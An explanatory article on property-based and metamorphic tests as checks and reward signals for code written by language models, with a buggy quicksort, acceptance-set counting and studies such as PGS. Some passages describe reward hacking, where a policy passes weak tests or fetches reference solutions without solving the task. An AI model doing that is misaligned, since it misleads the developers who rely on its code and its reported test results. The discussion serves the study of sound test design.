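# Property-based and metamorphic tests as checks on generated code

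## What are these tests, and why do they need no expected output?

A software test runs a program on some input and decides whether the result is acceptable. In the most familiar kind, the example-based test, someone picks an input and writes down the correct output, and the test compares it with what the program returns. Property-based tests and metamorphic tests don't need that written answer. A property-based test checks that a general rule holds on many computer-generated inputs, for instance that a sorting function returns its numbers in order. A metamorphic test runs the same program two or more times on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related in the right way. Both methods are older than the language models that now write code, and they are relevant to those models because the code the models write has to be graded.

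### How tests grade generated code

A system can have a model write several candidate programs and keep the one that passes the most tests, or it can give the model a failing test so it can fix the program. *Code-A1* (2026), a paper on training a code-writing model and a test-writing model against each other, describes both uses and a third, in which developers use the share of tests passed as a signal for training the model.

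That third use is reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes a program to solve a programming problem. The training system runs the program against a set of tests and converts the outcome into a number, the reward. It then updates the policy's parameters to make programs with higher rewards more likely. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write short test suites, says this approach is appealing because running code gives objective feedback without the need to train a second model to judge quality.

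The simplest reward is all or nothing. Take a program $C$ and a test suite $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs $I_j$ with expected outputs $O_j$. The reward, as *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) sets it out, is

$$R(C,\mathcal{T}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every pair in } \mathcal{T},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

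where $\mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j)$ is whatever $C$ outputs on $I_j$. In practice this takes a few lines of code. A sample function in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the program and the tests in a temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 if any test fails or time runs out.

The formula gives a program its point for matching the $O_j$ and doesn't include the task itself, so the reward is only as good as the tests. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting what the check fails to enforce instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats it as a special case of the false positive, an incorrect solution that passes. The paper attributes ordinary false positives to gaps in the tests, whereas a hacking agent uses leaked information, for example by fetching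 the reference solution from the internet. Training makes this distinction less clear, because a wrong program that passes by accident is also rewarded, and the next update makes programs like it more common.

### The oracle problem

A test's oracle is whatever decides if a program's behaviour on an input is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. They report that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had produced many advances, but none that settled whether the resulting outputs were right. Determining this is the oracle problem.

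An exact oracle gives the one right output for each input, which is what the $O_j$ in the reward formula are meant to be. Inputs are easy to produce, since anyone can type in a list of numbers or a road map, but finding the right output may be as hard as the task itself. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) remarks that on a network of any size the only trivial check is whether the route follows existing connections. To be sure that no shorter route exists, a tester more or less needs a program that already solves the problem.

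People have checked the output of much industrial software by inspecting it themselves. This safeguard is weaker for generated code, because non-experts increasingly rely on code they cannot reliably validate, as Ma (2026) observes in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. Asking a model for the expected output does not help much, since the model has to predict what a correct program would return without having one to run. *Nexus* (2025) traces most faulty model-written tests to the expected output rather than the input. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) concludes that the better of two models is still too error-prone to serve as a reward oracle. A model that sees the code may also write a test that records what the code does instead of what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points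 out that such a test passes on the faulty program.

### A sorting function with a bug

Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, picks one element of a list as the pivot, puts the smaller elements on one side and the larger ones on the other, and sorts each side the same way. The version below loses elements equal to the pivot, a bug that *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses as an illustration.

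```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) == 0:
        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [n for n in rest if n < pivot]
    larger = [n for n in rest if n > pivot]   # n == pivot lands in neither
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

On `[3, 1, 3, 2]` the pivot is 3. The 1 and the 2 go to the smaller side, nothing goes to the larger side, and the second 3 disappears, so the function returns `[1, 2, 3]` instead of `[1, 2, 3, 3]`. For any list, it returns the distinct values in sorted order, which is correct when the list has no repeats. An example-based test with a correct expected output therefore misses the bug if its list has no repeats.

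Suppose instead that a model picks the revealing input but makes the same slip as the code:

```python
assert quicksort([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The test passes the faulty function and fails a correct quicksort. Using it as a reward is worse than using no test, because it rewards the policy for the bug and not for fixing it.

### Property-based tests

A property is a rule that a program's inputs and outputs must satisfy for every valid input. In the notation of Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, a program $f$ takes inputs from a set $X$, and a precondition $pre$ marks out the valid ones. A test of the property $P$ then approximates the claim

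$$\forall x \in X:\; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

that is, whenever $x$ meets the precondition, $x$ and the output $f(x)$ together satisfy $P$. The test can only approximate this claim, by sampling, since $X$ is usually too large to work through. For sorting, a suitable $P$ has two halves: the output is in order, and it holds the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. In Python, with the testing library Hypothesis, it looks like this:

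```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sorting(items):
    result = quicksort(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

The test does not include a sorted list as expected output. Its first line names the generator, the code that draws the inputs (called a "strategy" in Hypothesis). A runner then calls the test function on one drawn list after another, 100 by default, and ends the search if an assertion fails. The test needs both assertions because, as Naziri and colleagues note, a quicksort that drops elements still passes a check for order alone.

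Sorting needs no precondition because every list of integers is a valid input, but inserting a number into an ordered list does, because the result must be in order only if the original list was. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, use this case to explain the two ways of handling preconditions. Their tool can discard each candidate input that breaks the condition and draw another, up to a default limit of 1,000 candidates, or the tester can write a generator that builds only ordered lists.

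Eventually the runner will draw a list with a repeat, such as `[7, -2, 7, 40, 11]`. The faulty quicksort returns four numbers instead of five, so the second assertion fails. Before reporting this counterexample, the library shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. It can delete -2, 40 and 11 without losing the failure. It cannot delete either 7, but it can turn both into 0. The programmer sees `[0, 0]`, the simplest failing list, whose only notable feature is that its two elements are equal.

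Shrinking also helps with bugs that nobody planted. *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019), by David MacIver, who wrote Hypothesis, describes a test of Python code for the password-hashing library Argon2. The test hashed a password and verified the password against the hash, while varying five numerical settings. The shrunk counterexample had an empty password and the smallest possible value for every setting except the hash length, which was 513. The failure disappeared at 512; longer hashes hit a fixed-size buffer in the underlying C code. The article also recommends starting with the round-trip property, a simple rule that an operation followed by its inverse must return the original value. Writing dates as text and reading them back exposed a bug in the date library dateutil, which swapped the year and month in a date from the year 5, but only because the seconds were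 also 5.

QuickCheck, a Haskell module of about 300 lines, gave the method its modern form. Claessen and Hughes credit an older system, DAISTS, with turning equations from a specification directly into tests. Andy Gill, a QuickCheck user, added shrinking because the counterexamples were sometimes too large to understand. Hypothesis brought the approach to Python, and MacIver (2015), in *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, described it as based on QuickCheck and as a way to turn unit tests into generative ones.

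### Metamorphic tests

Chen and colleagues started from the complaint that testers investigate failed tests but set aside passed ones, even though a passed test may still hold useful information. They proposed assuming that the program has a bug despite its correct-looking output, and using the old input and output to build new inputs that would expose it. In one of their examples, a search program looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly answers "position 6". But the program skips an element each time it moves to the right-hand part of the list. Searching for the neighbours 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, exposes the fault.

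In that case the list itself supplies the expected positions. The shortest-route program has no such source of expected answers, so the test must rely on a relation between runs. If every connection runs both ways, the shortest route from B to A must be as long as the shortest route from A to B. A tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths without knowing the true length. If they differ, at least one is wrong, though they could also match and both be wrong.

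In what is now the standard vocabulary, a tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks that the outputs satisfy an expected relation. The input change and the output relation together are called a metamorphic relation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the sine function as an example: few people know $\sin(12)$ offhand, but it must equal $\sin(\pi - 12)$. Programmers had used such identities to check numerical code before 1998. According to the survey, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. For instance, a search engine should not return more results when the user adds a keyword. The formal definition in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also allows relations that involve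 more than two runs, and follow-up inputs that depend on the source run's output as well as its input. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) attributes the appeal of metamorphic relations to reuse, since someone can define a relation once and apply it to any number of generated inputs.

The obvious relation for sorting is that shuffling the list must not change the output, but the faulty quicksort satisfies it. The source `[3, 1, 3, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 3]`, and so does the shuffled follow-up `[1, 3, 2, 3]`. The same happens on every other list, because the quicksort returns only the distinct values and shuffling does not change those. The shuffle test would, however, catch a function that returned its input unchanged. A different relation catches the quicksort bug. Appending a copy of an element already in the list must make the output one element longer. The source `[0]` gives `[0]`,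 but the follow-up `[0, 0]` also gives `[0]`, so the test fails.

A tester can also write this second relation in Hypothesis, with a generator for the source lists, so the two methods overlap. One of the first laws in the QuickCheck paper is metamorphic. Reversing two joined lists must give the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the opposite order, so checking the law takes three runs of the reversing function.

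### What "oracle-free" means

These tests are usually called "oracle-free", but that overstates the case, and Zheng and colleagues prefer "oracle-alleviating". Nobody has to supply the exact output, but the property is still a partial oracle because it decides whether behaviour is acceptable. It expresses a necessary condition of correctness, which wrong programs can also meet, as the faulty quicksort does when its input is shuffled.

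Someone must also supply a sound property, meaning one that every correct program satisfies. An unsound property rejects some correct code. (Barr and colleagues use "sound" differently, calling an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour.) A test failure caused by an unsound property or an invalid generated input is a false alarm.

Writing true rules is harder than it looks. Claessen and Hughes tried QuickCheck on their own program for unification, the task of finding substitutions for variables that make two expressions identical. The tool found no errors in the program but several in the specification. For example, they had stated as obvious that applying a substitution a second time changes nothing. This is false for cyclic substitutions, in which a variable reappears inside its own replacement, so they had to add a precondition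 to exclude them. They thought getting the specification right was perhaps more work than writing the program.

An equivalent mistake is possible in the quicksort test. A model that wrongly treats sorting as removing repeats may write `a < b` where the test above has `a <= b`, and compare the sets of elements instead of their counts. The faulty function then passes on every list the generator can produce, and the correct one fails on `[0, 0]`. This is the same error as in the bad example-based test, but it now affects every list with a repeat instead of just one list.

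## How much does each kind of property pin down?

A sound property may still accept wrong programs, as the shuffle test accepted the quicksort that drops duplicates. How many it accepts depends on what the property requires of each output and which inputs the test draws.

### Acceptance sets

For any one valid input $x$, a property $P$ splits the conceivable outputs $y$ into those that pass and those that fail. The outputs that pass are its acceptance set:

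$$A_P(x) = \{\,y : P(x, y)\,\}.$$

With an exact oracle this set has a single member. A sound property's set contains the right output, usually along with wrong ones.

For a sorting function given `[3, 1, 2]`, there are $3^3 = 27$ three-element outputs that use only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Ten of them are in order, from `[1, 1, 1]` to `[3, 3, 3]`, and six are rearrangements of the input. Only `[1, 2, 3]` is both. A test accepts only outputs that satisfy every property it checks, so adding a sound property can shrink the set of accepted outputs but never removes the right answer.

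The same counting works for whole programs, but the choices multiply because a program may return any accepted output for each input. If the 27 lists are the only possible inputs and outputs, order alone accepts $10^{27}$ different functions, including one that always returns `[1, 1, 1]`. The rearrangement rule alone accepts $6^6 \times 3^{18}$, about 18 trillion, because six of the lists have six arrangements each, 18 have three, and three have one. Both rules together accept exactly one function, sorting.

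### What each kind lets through

*Choosing properties for property-based testing*, a tutorial on the programming website F# for Fun and Profit, lists seven patterns for people who can't think of a property to write. A companion piece, *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), describes an imaginary programmer who writes whatever code will pass the tests and nothing better. Asking what this programmer would submit is a good way to find out what a property leaves open, and it is even more useful if training rewards a model for passing the tests.

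Output invariants, the simplest pattern, state something true of every correct output, such as that a sorted list is in order. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1* shows that a function that always returns an empty list passes this check, because an empty list has no pair of elements out of order. That function fails if the output must also be as long as the input, but a function that repeats the first element to the required length passes both checks. It fails only when the output must be a rearrangement of the input. That rule takes some care to check. The tutorial's first attempt listed every permutation of the input, 3,628,800 of them for ten elements, and the test ran so long that the tutorial tells readers to cancel it.

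Invariants of data structures have the same weakness. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) describes properties of a binary search tree, which stores keys and values so that smaller keys lie to the left of larger ones. One natural set of tests checks that every operation returns a properly ordered tree. These tests would all pass even if every operation returned the empty tree, or if the insertion function deleted the key.

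A round-trip property constrains two functions only relative to each other. The equation $dec(enc(x)) = x$ holds for all $x$ if the encoder never gives two inputs the same encoding and the decoder reverses the encoder. The property catches lost information, so it is useful for code that saves and reloads data, but it doesn't determine which encoding to use. An encoder and a decoder that both return their input unchanged will pass, so a compressor can pass without compressing anything. Matching errors also pass. If one function writes the month where the file format requires the day, and the other reads the month from that same place, the pair recovers every date correctly, but other programs misread the file. Matching errors are more likely when one author, human or model, writes both functions from the same misreading of the format.

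Reversing a list twice restores it, but a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies this property. Hughes points out that an example-based test, which expects `[3, 2, 1]` from `[1, 2, 3]`, would catch this error.

An operation is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Sorting is idempotent, and so is removing the spaces at the end of a line. An idempotence test catches a function that removes only one of those spaces per call. But the test checks only that the function leaves its own outputs unchanged, so a function that does nothing passes, as does one that always returns the empty list. The faulty quicksort also passes, because it drops the duplicates on the first call and has none left to drop on the second.

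Metamorphic relations compare several outputs with each other, so they can miss an error that changes all of them in the same way. Suppose two-way roads connect towns A and B (2 km), B and C (3 km), and A and C (10 km). The shortest route from A to C runs through B and is 5 km long. A program that doubles every distance reports 10 km in both directions, which satisfies the rule that the two must be equal. Hughes recalls another relation, from Chen and colleagues, which requires the reported route to be no longer than the best route through a neighbouring town. The doubling program breaks this rule because it reports 6 km from B to C, and adding the 2 km road from A to B gives 8 km, less than the 10 km it reports from A to C. A program that answers 0 for every pair of towns still passes both tests.

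An equation closes this gap. Write $w(s,n)$ for the length of the road from $s$ to a neighbour $n$, and $d(s,t)$ for the reported distance from $s$ to $t$. For any two different towns, require

$$d(s,t) = \min_{n}\,\bigl(w(s,n) + d(n,t)\bigr),$$

and require $d(t,t) = 0$. If every road has a positive length and some route connects every pair of towns, only the true distances fit. Moving from $s$ to whichever neighbour gives the minimum lowers the reported distance by exactly the length of the road, and repeating this must end at $t$ with 0, so the reported distance is the length of a real route. The inequality has already ruled out anything longer than the shortest one. This test never contains an expected distance, yet it accepts only correct answers, provided it checks the equation for every pair of towns in the network.

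A set of relations can easily seem complete when it isn't. F# for Fun and Profit builds such a set for addition. The order of the two numbers must not matter, but multiplication also passes that test. Adding 1 twice must equal adding 2, but a function that always returns 0 passes both tests. Adding 0 must change nothing, which rules out the constant function. The tutorial then gives an incorrect program that passes all three tests by adding if either number is below 10 and multiplying otherwise. Testing associativity, the rule that $(x+y)+z = x+(y+z)$, exposed that program after 38 random inputs.

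Even the four rules together don't define addition. A program can swap 3 and 4 wherever they occur in its inputs, add, and make the same swap in its result. It satisfies all four rules for every choice of integers but returns 4 for 1 + 2. As with the matching encoder and decoder, the rules relate results to one another, and a consistent relabelling preserves those relations. The example-based test 1 + 2 = 3 catches the error, so it can be worth keeping a few such tests alongside the properties.

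Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a test can check a prime factorisation by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. Together, these checks determine the answer except for the order of the factors, but without the second, a program could "factorise" 91 as 91. The check is weaker in the maze example in F# for Fun and Profit, where a test can easily confirm that a path leads out of the maze but not that it is the shortest. The tutorial also tests a function that splits text at commas by joining the pieces again and comparing the result with the original, but a function that returns the whole text as a single piece would pass too.

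Some property-based tests in published projects accept wrong outputs. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test from Google's Caliban project for a function that merges two dictionaries, where the second overrides the first. The test checks that the result contains every entry of the second dictionary, and every entry of the first unless the second replaced it. It doesn't check that the result contains nothing else, so a merge function that added an invented entry would pass.

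Comparison with a trusted implementation constrains the output most. The test runs a second program on the same input and requires the same output, so the acceptance set is again a single output. The second program can be much simpler than the first, for example a slow brute-force search that checks a fast algorithm. Hughes uses an ordered list of keys and values as the reference for his search tree and calls such properties model-based. He also warns against rewriting the tested function inside the test, because this takes as much work as writing the original and is likely to repeat its misconceptions. If the reference is correct, it is an exact oracle, so the method is no longer oracle-free in any useful sense.

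### Eight faulty search trees

Hughes planted eight bugs in the search tree, one per version, and ran every property against every version. The checks for a properly ordered tree missed five of the eight. Postconditions, which relate the result of one call to its arguments (after inserting a key, looking it up must return its value), together caught all eight, as did the metamorphic group and the model-based group. The model-based group needed only one property per operation, while individual metamorphic properties often missed bugs in the function they tested.

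Preconditions account for some of the misses. One metamorphic property is that the order of two insertions doesn't matter. This is false if both use the same key, because the later value replaces the earlier one. Hughes repaired the property in two ways, both sound. The first version skips inputs with equal keys, so it cannot check that the later value is kept, and it failed on only one of the eight faulty trees. The second keeps those inputs and specifies the correct result for them, and it failed on three.

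He also measured how many random inputs each property needed to expose a bug, excluding one bug that corrupted the generated trees themselves. Model-based properties needed 5.8 inputs on average, metamorphic ones 56 and postconditions 77. For one bug in the function that merges two trees, the postcondition needed 50 inputs and the model-based property 8.4, although the two are logically equivalent. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, while the model-based property compares every key and value, so it fails whenever any of them is wrong.

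### What sampling misses

A wrong program outside the acceptance set still has to meet an input that reveals it. Let $p$ be the probability that a single random draw triggers the bug and makes the check fail. A draw misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws find it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With Hypothesis's default of 100 draws, a test has about a 63% chance of finding a bug with $p = 0.01$ and about a 10% chance of finding one with $p = 0.001$. A 95% chance takes roughly $3/p$ draws, or 300 and 3,000 for these two bugs. The hardest case in Hughes's experiment, a metamorphic property that needed 714 inputs on average, corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.0014, so by the formula a run of 100 would find that bug about one time in eight.

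Many developers draw fewer than 100 inputs. Of the tests in de Oliveira and colleagues' sample that set the number explicitly, 37% used 10, the most common choice, followed by 20. Ten draws find the first of the two bugs about 10% of the time and the second about 1% of the time. But many bugs are far easier to trigger. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted small faults in the code of 40 projects and varied the number of inputs. Of the faults that the property-based tests found at all, they found 76% within the first 20 inputs. This supports using short runs as a first filter, but the percentage excludes faults that the tests never found, including those that only rare inputs trigger.

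The generator also affects $p$. Many bugs appear only when two values are equal, such as the repeated element that exposes the faulty quicksort. In Hughes's experiments, two integers from QuickCheck's built-in generator were equal in about 3.3% of draws. Uniform draws from all 64-bit integers would practically never be equal, so the false property that no two integers are equal could pass its tests. Choosing keys from a smaller range raised the figure to 9.3%. It also raised the share of trials in which a randomly chosen key was present in the tree from 21% to 55%, so fewer tests merely confirmed that absent keys were absent.

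Such generators take work to get right. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis, and more than a third were about generating inputs. When a tester knows that a boundary matters, F# for Fun and Profit recommends testing it explicitly instead of relying on random inputs. It separately tests two ways of writing Roman numerals on the numbers from 3999 to 4001.

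Drawing more test inputs helps only with bugs that can make the property fail. A program that doubles every distance passes the symmetry test on every network, so going from ten draws to a million would not expose the bug.

### Which kinds developers write

De Oliveira and colleagues found 7,612 property-based tests in 244 Python projects that use Hypothesis, including NumPy and PyTorch, and sorted a random sample of 367 tests by kind.

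| Kind of property | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Same result as a trusted implementation | 30.0% |
| Invariant that the operation preserves | 17.4% |
| Result easier to check than to compute | 16.1% |
| Round trip | 13.9% |
| Same result by a different order of operations | 6.5% |
| Invalid input raises the right exception | 4.9% |
| Program does not crash | 4.4% |
| Output within expected bounds | 4.4% |
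| Idempotence | 0% |
| Other | 2.5% |

Two of the researchers classified the tests independently, then settled their differences in discussion. Their initial agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the smaller gaps in the table may not mean much. For instance, splitting text and rejoining it could be classified as a round trip or as a result that is easy to check. The first row leads by enough that it would still come first if some tests were mislabelled.

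That lead matters for generated code because the most popular kind of property is also the one that needs a trusted implementation, which a new programming task often lacks. Sometimes the trusted implementation is only a line long. For example, a test in the data library Polars checks a conversion to milliseconds against ordinary Python arithmetic. But for a task that nobody has solved in a simpler way, the tester has to combine weaker kinds of property.

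Tests written by a language model show a different mix. Naziri and colleagues had a coding agent write property-based tests for ten programs, including databases and compilers, and classified the main check in each of 500 tests. By their weighted estimate, 54% tested a condition on one outcome, 21% related two runs, 19% compared the program with another implementation and 3.5% were round trips. The share of comparisons with another implementation is lower partly because the two studies classify tests differently. Naziri and colleagues count a check against an expected output that the test computes as a condition on one outcome, whereas de Oliveira and colleagues put the Polars test under trusted implementations. The tested programs also differ, so the figures don't show that models avoid reference implementations.

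The size of a property's acceptance set also doesn't predict how many bugs the property finds. Ravi and Coblenz report that tests for exceptions, for membership in a collection and for the type of a result were over 19 times more effective at finding planted faults than other kinds, yet a type check accepts an enormous number of wrong outputs. This is probably because small accidental faults often do crude damage, such as a crash or a missing result, which even a loose property rejects. A programmer trying to pass the property would avoid such damage, so results on planted faults may overstate how well loose properties check code from a policy rewarded for passing them.

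Knowing which kind of property applies is also not enough to write the test. Hypothesis includes a tool, Ghostwriter, that fills in templates for several kinds, including round trips and comparisons. De Oliveira and colleagues tried it on 203 real tests of the kinds it supports. It could fully generate 37, another 61 needed changes by hand, and the remaining 105 didn't fit its templates.

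## Do models get properties right more often than expected outputs?

The usual argument for properties starts with the errors in model-written tests. *Nexus* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, wrote complete tests from the problem descriptions in seven benchmarks. The researchers then determined by hand why each incorrect test was wrong. On six of the benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, 88.9% were in the expected output. The entry for the seventh benchmark, TestEval, lists 0% for input errors and leaves the expected-output figure blank. That figure would be 100% if every error belongs to one of the two categories.

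These are shares of the incorrect tests, so they don't show how many tests were incorrect. To measure that, the researchers took 20 inputs per problem and compared the model's predicted outputs with those of the benchmark's own solution. GPT-4.1-nano got 72% of the outputs right on HumanEval but only 31% on LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. The larger GPT-4.1-mini got 80% and 46% right. Even on HumanEval, the smaller model got all 20 outputs right for only 16% of the problems, and the larger one for 27%. A reward that requires every test to pass would have rejected a correct program on most of these simple problems.

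Better prompting makes models somewhat more accurate at predicting expected outputs. The Nexus system has the model discuss each expected output in four roles, check it against a program the model has written, and revise it if the two disagree. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on LiveCodeBench to about 57%. One of the four roles considers properties, such as the rule that a sorted list must be a rearrangement of the input, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on HumanEval and 4.5 on TestEval. So thinking about properties seems to help a model even when it has to produce the exact output.

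For a property-based test, the model has to write a rule instead of an expected output and a generator instead of an input, and it can get either one wrong. Removing expected outputs, which account for 80% to 91% of the errors, therefore may not reduce errors by that much.

### Checking compared with solving

He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, argue that the rule is easier to get right than the expected output. In their prime factorisation example, a model that forgets about repeated factors may write a program that returns `[2, 3]` for 12 and a test that expects the same wrong answer, as in the quicksort example. The researchers call this a "cycle of self-deception". The rule that the factors must multiply to the original number exposes the error, since 2 × 3 is 6, not 12, and the model can write that rule without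 factorising anything.

The example illustrates the asymmetry of verification, the principle that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this principle on 100 LiveCodeBench problems with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They measured how often the model solved a problem and how often it wrote a property that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. They call the second rate verification accuracy.

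| Difficulty | Solved the problem | Wrote a working check | Working check after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 problems) | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium (34) | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard (34) | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| All (100) | 63.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Of the 34 hard problems, the model solved 11 and wrote a working check for 26, a large gap even for a sample this small. For at least 15 problems, it wrote a check that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones but did not produce a correct program.

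Verification accuracy requires more than soundness, because a check that accepts every solution is sound but can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. How strict a property must be to score well depends on the incorrect solutions used, since even a loose property rejects obviously wrong ones.

The experiment also compares checking with solving rather than with predicting outputs. Predicting one output can be easier than writing the program, because a model can work out the sorted order of `[3, 1, 2]` without knowing any sorting algorithm. The 87% can't be compared directly with the 31% or 46% from Nexus, because the models and problems differ, and one paper reports a share of problems while the other reports a share of individual outputs. A fair comparison would have the same model write both kinds of test for the same problems, which neither paper does.

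The last column of the table depends on trusted data, namely the few public examples that usually come with a programming problem. Each example gives an input and its correct output, and filtering discards any property that rejects one of them. On the hard problems, this raised the number of working checks from 26 to 30. Properties have an advantage over expected outputs here because a property applies to every input, so a single correct example can refute it. For instance, any public example with a repeated number exposes the `a < b` mistake in the sorting test. An example can directly refute an expected output only if both have the same input.

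But the filter depends on correct outputs that someone has already supplied. When a task comes without examples, the unfiltered figures apply, which show that nearly one in four hard problems has no working check.

### Using the checks to repair code

He and colleagues built these ideas into a system for repairing programs, the Property-Generated Solver or PGS, and presented a revised version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under the title *PGS*. The system assigns two roles to language models. The Generator writes and repairs the program (it has nothing to do with the generator that draws test inputs), and the Tester writes the checks. They work in rounds:

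1. The Generator writes a program from the task description.
2. The Tester reads the task description and an example of a correct input and output. It proposes five properties, each as a Python function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.
3. The Tester discards properties that reject a public example. It also looks for properties that reject wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program, since a property that accepts known errors is of little use.
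4. The Tester writes a script that produces random inputs, 64 per round.
5. The Tester inserts the checks into the program, so that a violation stops it with an error, and the system runs the result on the public examples and the new inputs.
6. From all the inputs that violate a property, the Tester picks the shortest, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The Generator receives this input, the wrong output and the violated property, and rewrites the program.

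The cycle ends when the program passes everything or after five repair attempts. Picking the shortest input serves the same purpose as shrinking in Hypothesis, but the Tester only chooses among failing inputs and doesn't simplify them.

He and colleagues compared PGS with other repair methods on the same models, giving each method five attempts and the same public examples. One of these methods, Self-Debugger, has the model explain its code and simulate a debugging session. Another, Self-Edit, has the model revise its code using the results of running it. The table gives the share of problems that the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved, according to tests withheld from every method. MBPP contains entry-level problems and CodeContests difficult contest problems.

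| Benchmark | Model alone | Best rival | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.3% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| MBPP | 73.8% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| CodeContests | 38.1% | 45.8% | 49.7% |

PGS came first for all six models on all four benchmarks. Its leads over the best rival are small, and results varied by one or two points between runs, so no single comparison is strong evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the six on HumanEval, PGS raised the CodeContests score from 42.1% to 55.9%, against 49.9% for the best rival. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing projects, the same model scored 70.2% with PGS and 65.5% with a standard coding agent.

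To measure how much each part of PGS contributes, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on LiveCodeBench, again with the DeepSeek model. Their starting point, which they labelled as feedback from raw mismatches between actual and expected outputs, gave 64.4%. Reporting the shortest failing input instead of a random one gave 67.2%. Switching to feedback about violated properties gave 68.5%, filtering the properties gave 71.6%, and allowing repeated repairs gave 76.5%. Of the total gain of 12.1 points, unfiltered properties added 1.3, which is within the variation between runs, and filtering them added 3.1. They take the modest gain from unfiltered properties as a sign that some of the generated properties were hallucinated or logically flawed.

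Even this comparison is uncertain. The paper elsewhere gives the same 64.4% as the model's score with no repair, which would mean that the first step measures more than a change of failing input. The paper also gives the final score as both 76.5% and 74.5%. A part added later might also have contributed more or less if it had been added first.

Another experiment covered only problems where the first program was wrong. On HumanEval, with the older DeepSeek-Coder-V2, feedback from the public tests repaired 23.1% of these programs and PGS repaired 53.8%. Feedback from all the hidden tests, with their correct expected outputs, repaired 76.9%. On LiveCodeBench, with the 32-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 17.4%, 34.0% and 40.8%. PGS therefore closed more than half of the gap between public-test and hidden-test feedback, but correct expected outputs still repaired more programs.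 PGS also ran the programs on many more inputs than the public-test method did, so its lead over that method is not due to the properties alone.

The choice of Tester made little difference. Qwen2.5-Coder solves only 31.8% of LiveCodeBench on its own, but when it wrote the checks for the DeepSeek model, the pair reached 74.9%, compared with 76.5% when DeepSeek wrote its own. This fits the claim that writing a check takes less ability than writing a solution. It also makes it less likely that the method works only when the same model fills both roles. But most of the gain came from shorter inputs and repeated attempts, so a weak Tester could not have lowered the score much.

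Some "properties" in PGS also require the model to solve the original task. The sample property in the Tester's prompt, written for a sorting problem, is an exact oracle because it sorts the input and compares the result with the output. In one of the paper's case studies, the inserted check simulates a ball-passing game step by step and compares the total with that of a faster algorithm whenever the game is short. This is a good test, but to write it, the model has to solve the problem by a slower method.

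### Repair with an unsound check

A successful repair doesn't show that the property behind it was sound. In another of the paper's case studies, the program has to find the lowest total cost of making all the characters in a string of 0s and 1s equal. Each operation inverts a stretch at the beginning or end of the string, and longer stretches cost more. The faulty program keeps two running costs, and the inserted checks require both to be finite. One of these checks fails on the string `0011`. Given this feedback, the model abandons its approach and writes a shorter, correct program.

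Traced by hand on `0011`, however, the faulty program returns the correct cost of 2. One of the two running costs starts at infinity, and they swap whenever the next character differs from the last, so one of them is always infinite. The checks therefore fail on every string that contains both characters, even when the returned cost is right. The program does have a bug, which shows up on `010`, but the failed check did not identify it.

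This did no harm in repair, because the program needed a rewrite and the failed check prompted one. The same check would be useless as a reward, because it would penalise any program that kept its costs this way, including a corrected one. Repair rates are therefore weak evidence about how often a model's properties are true.

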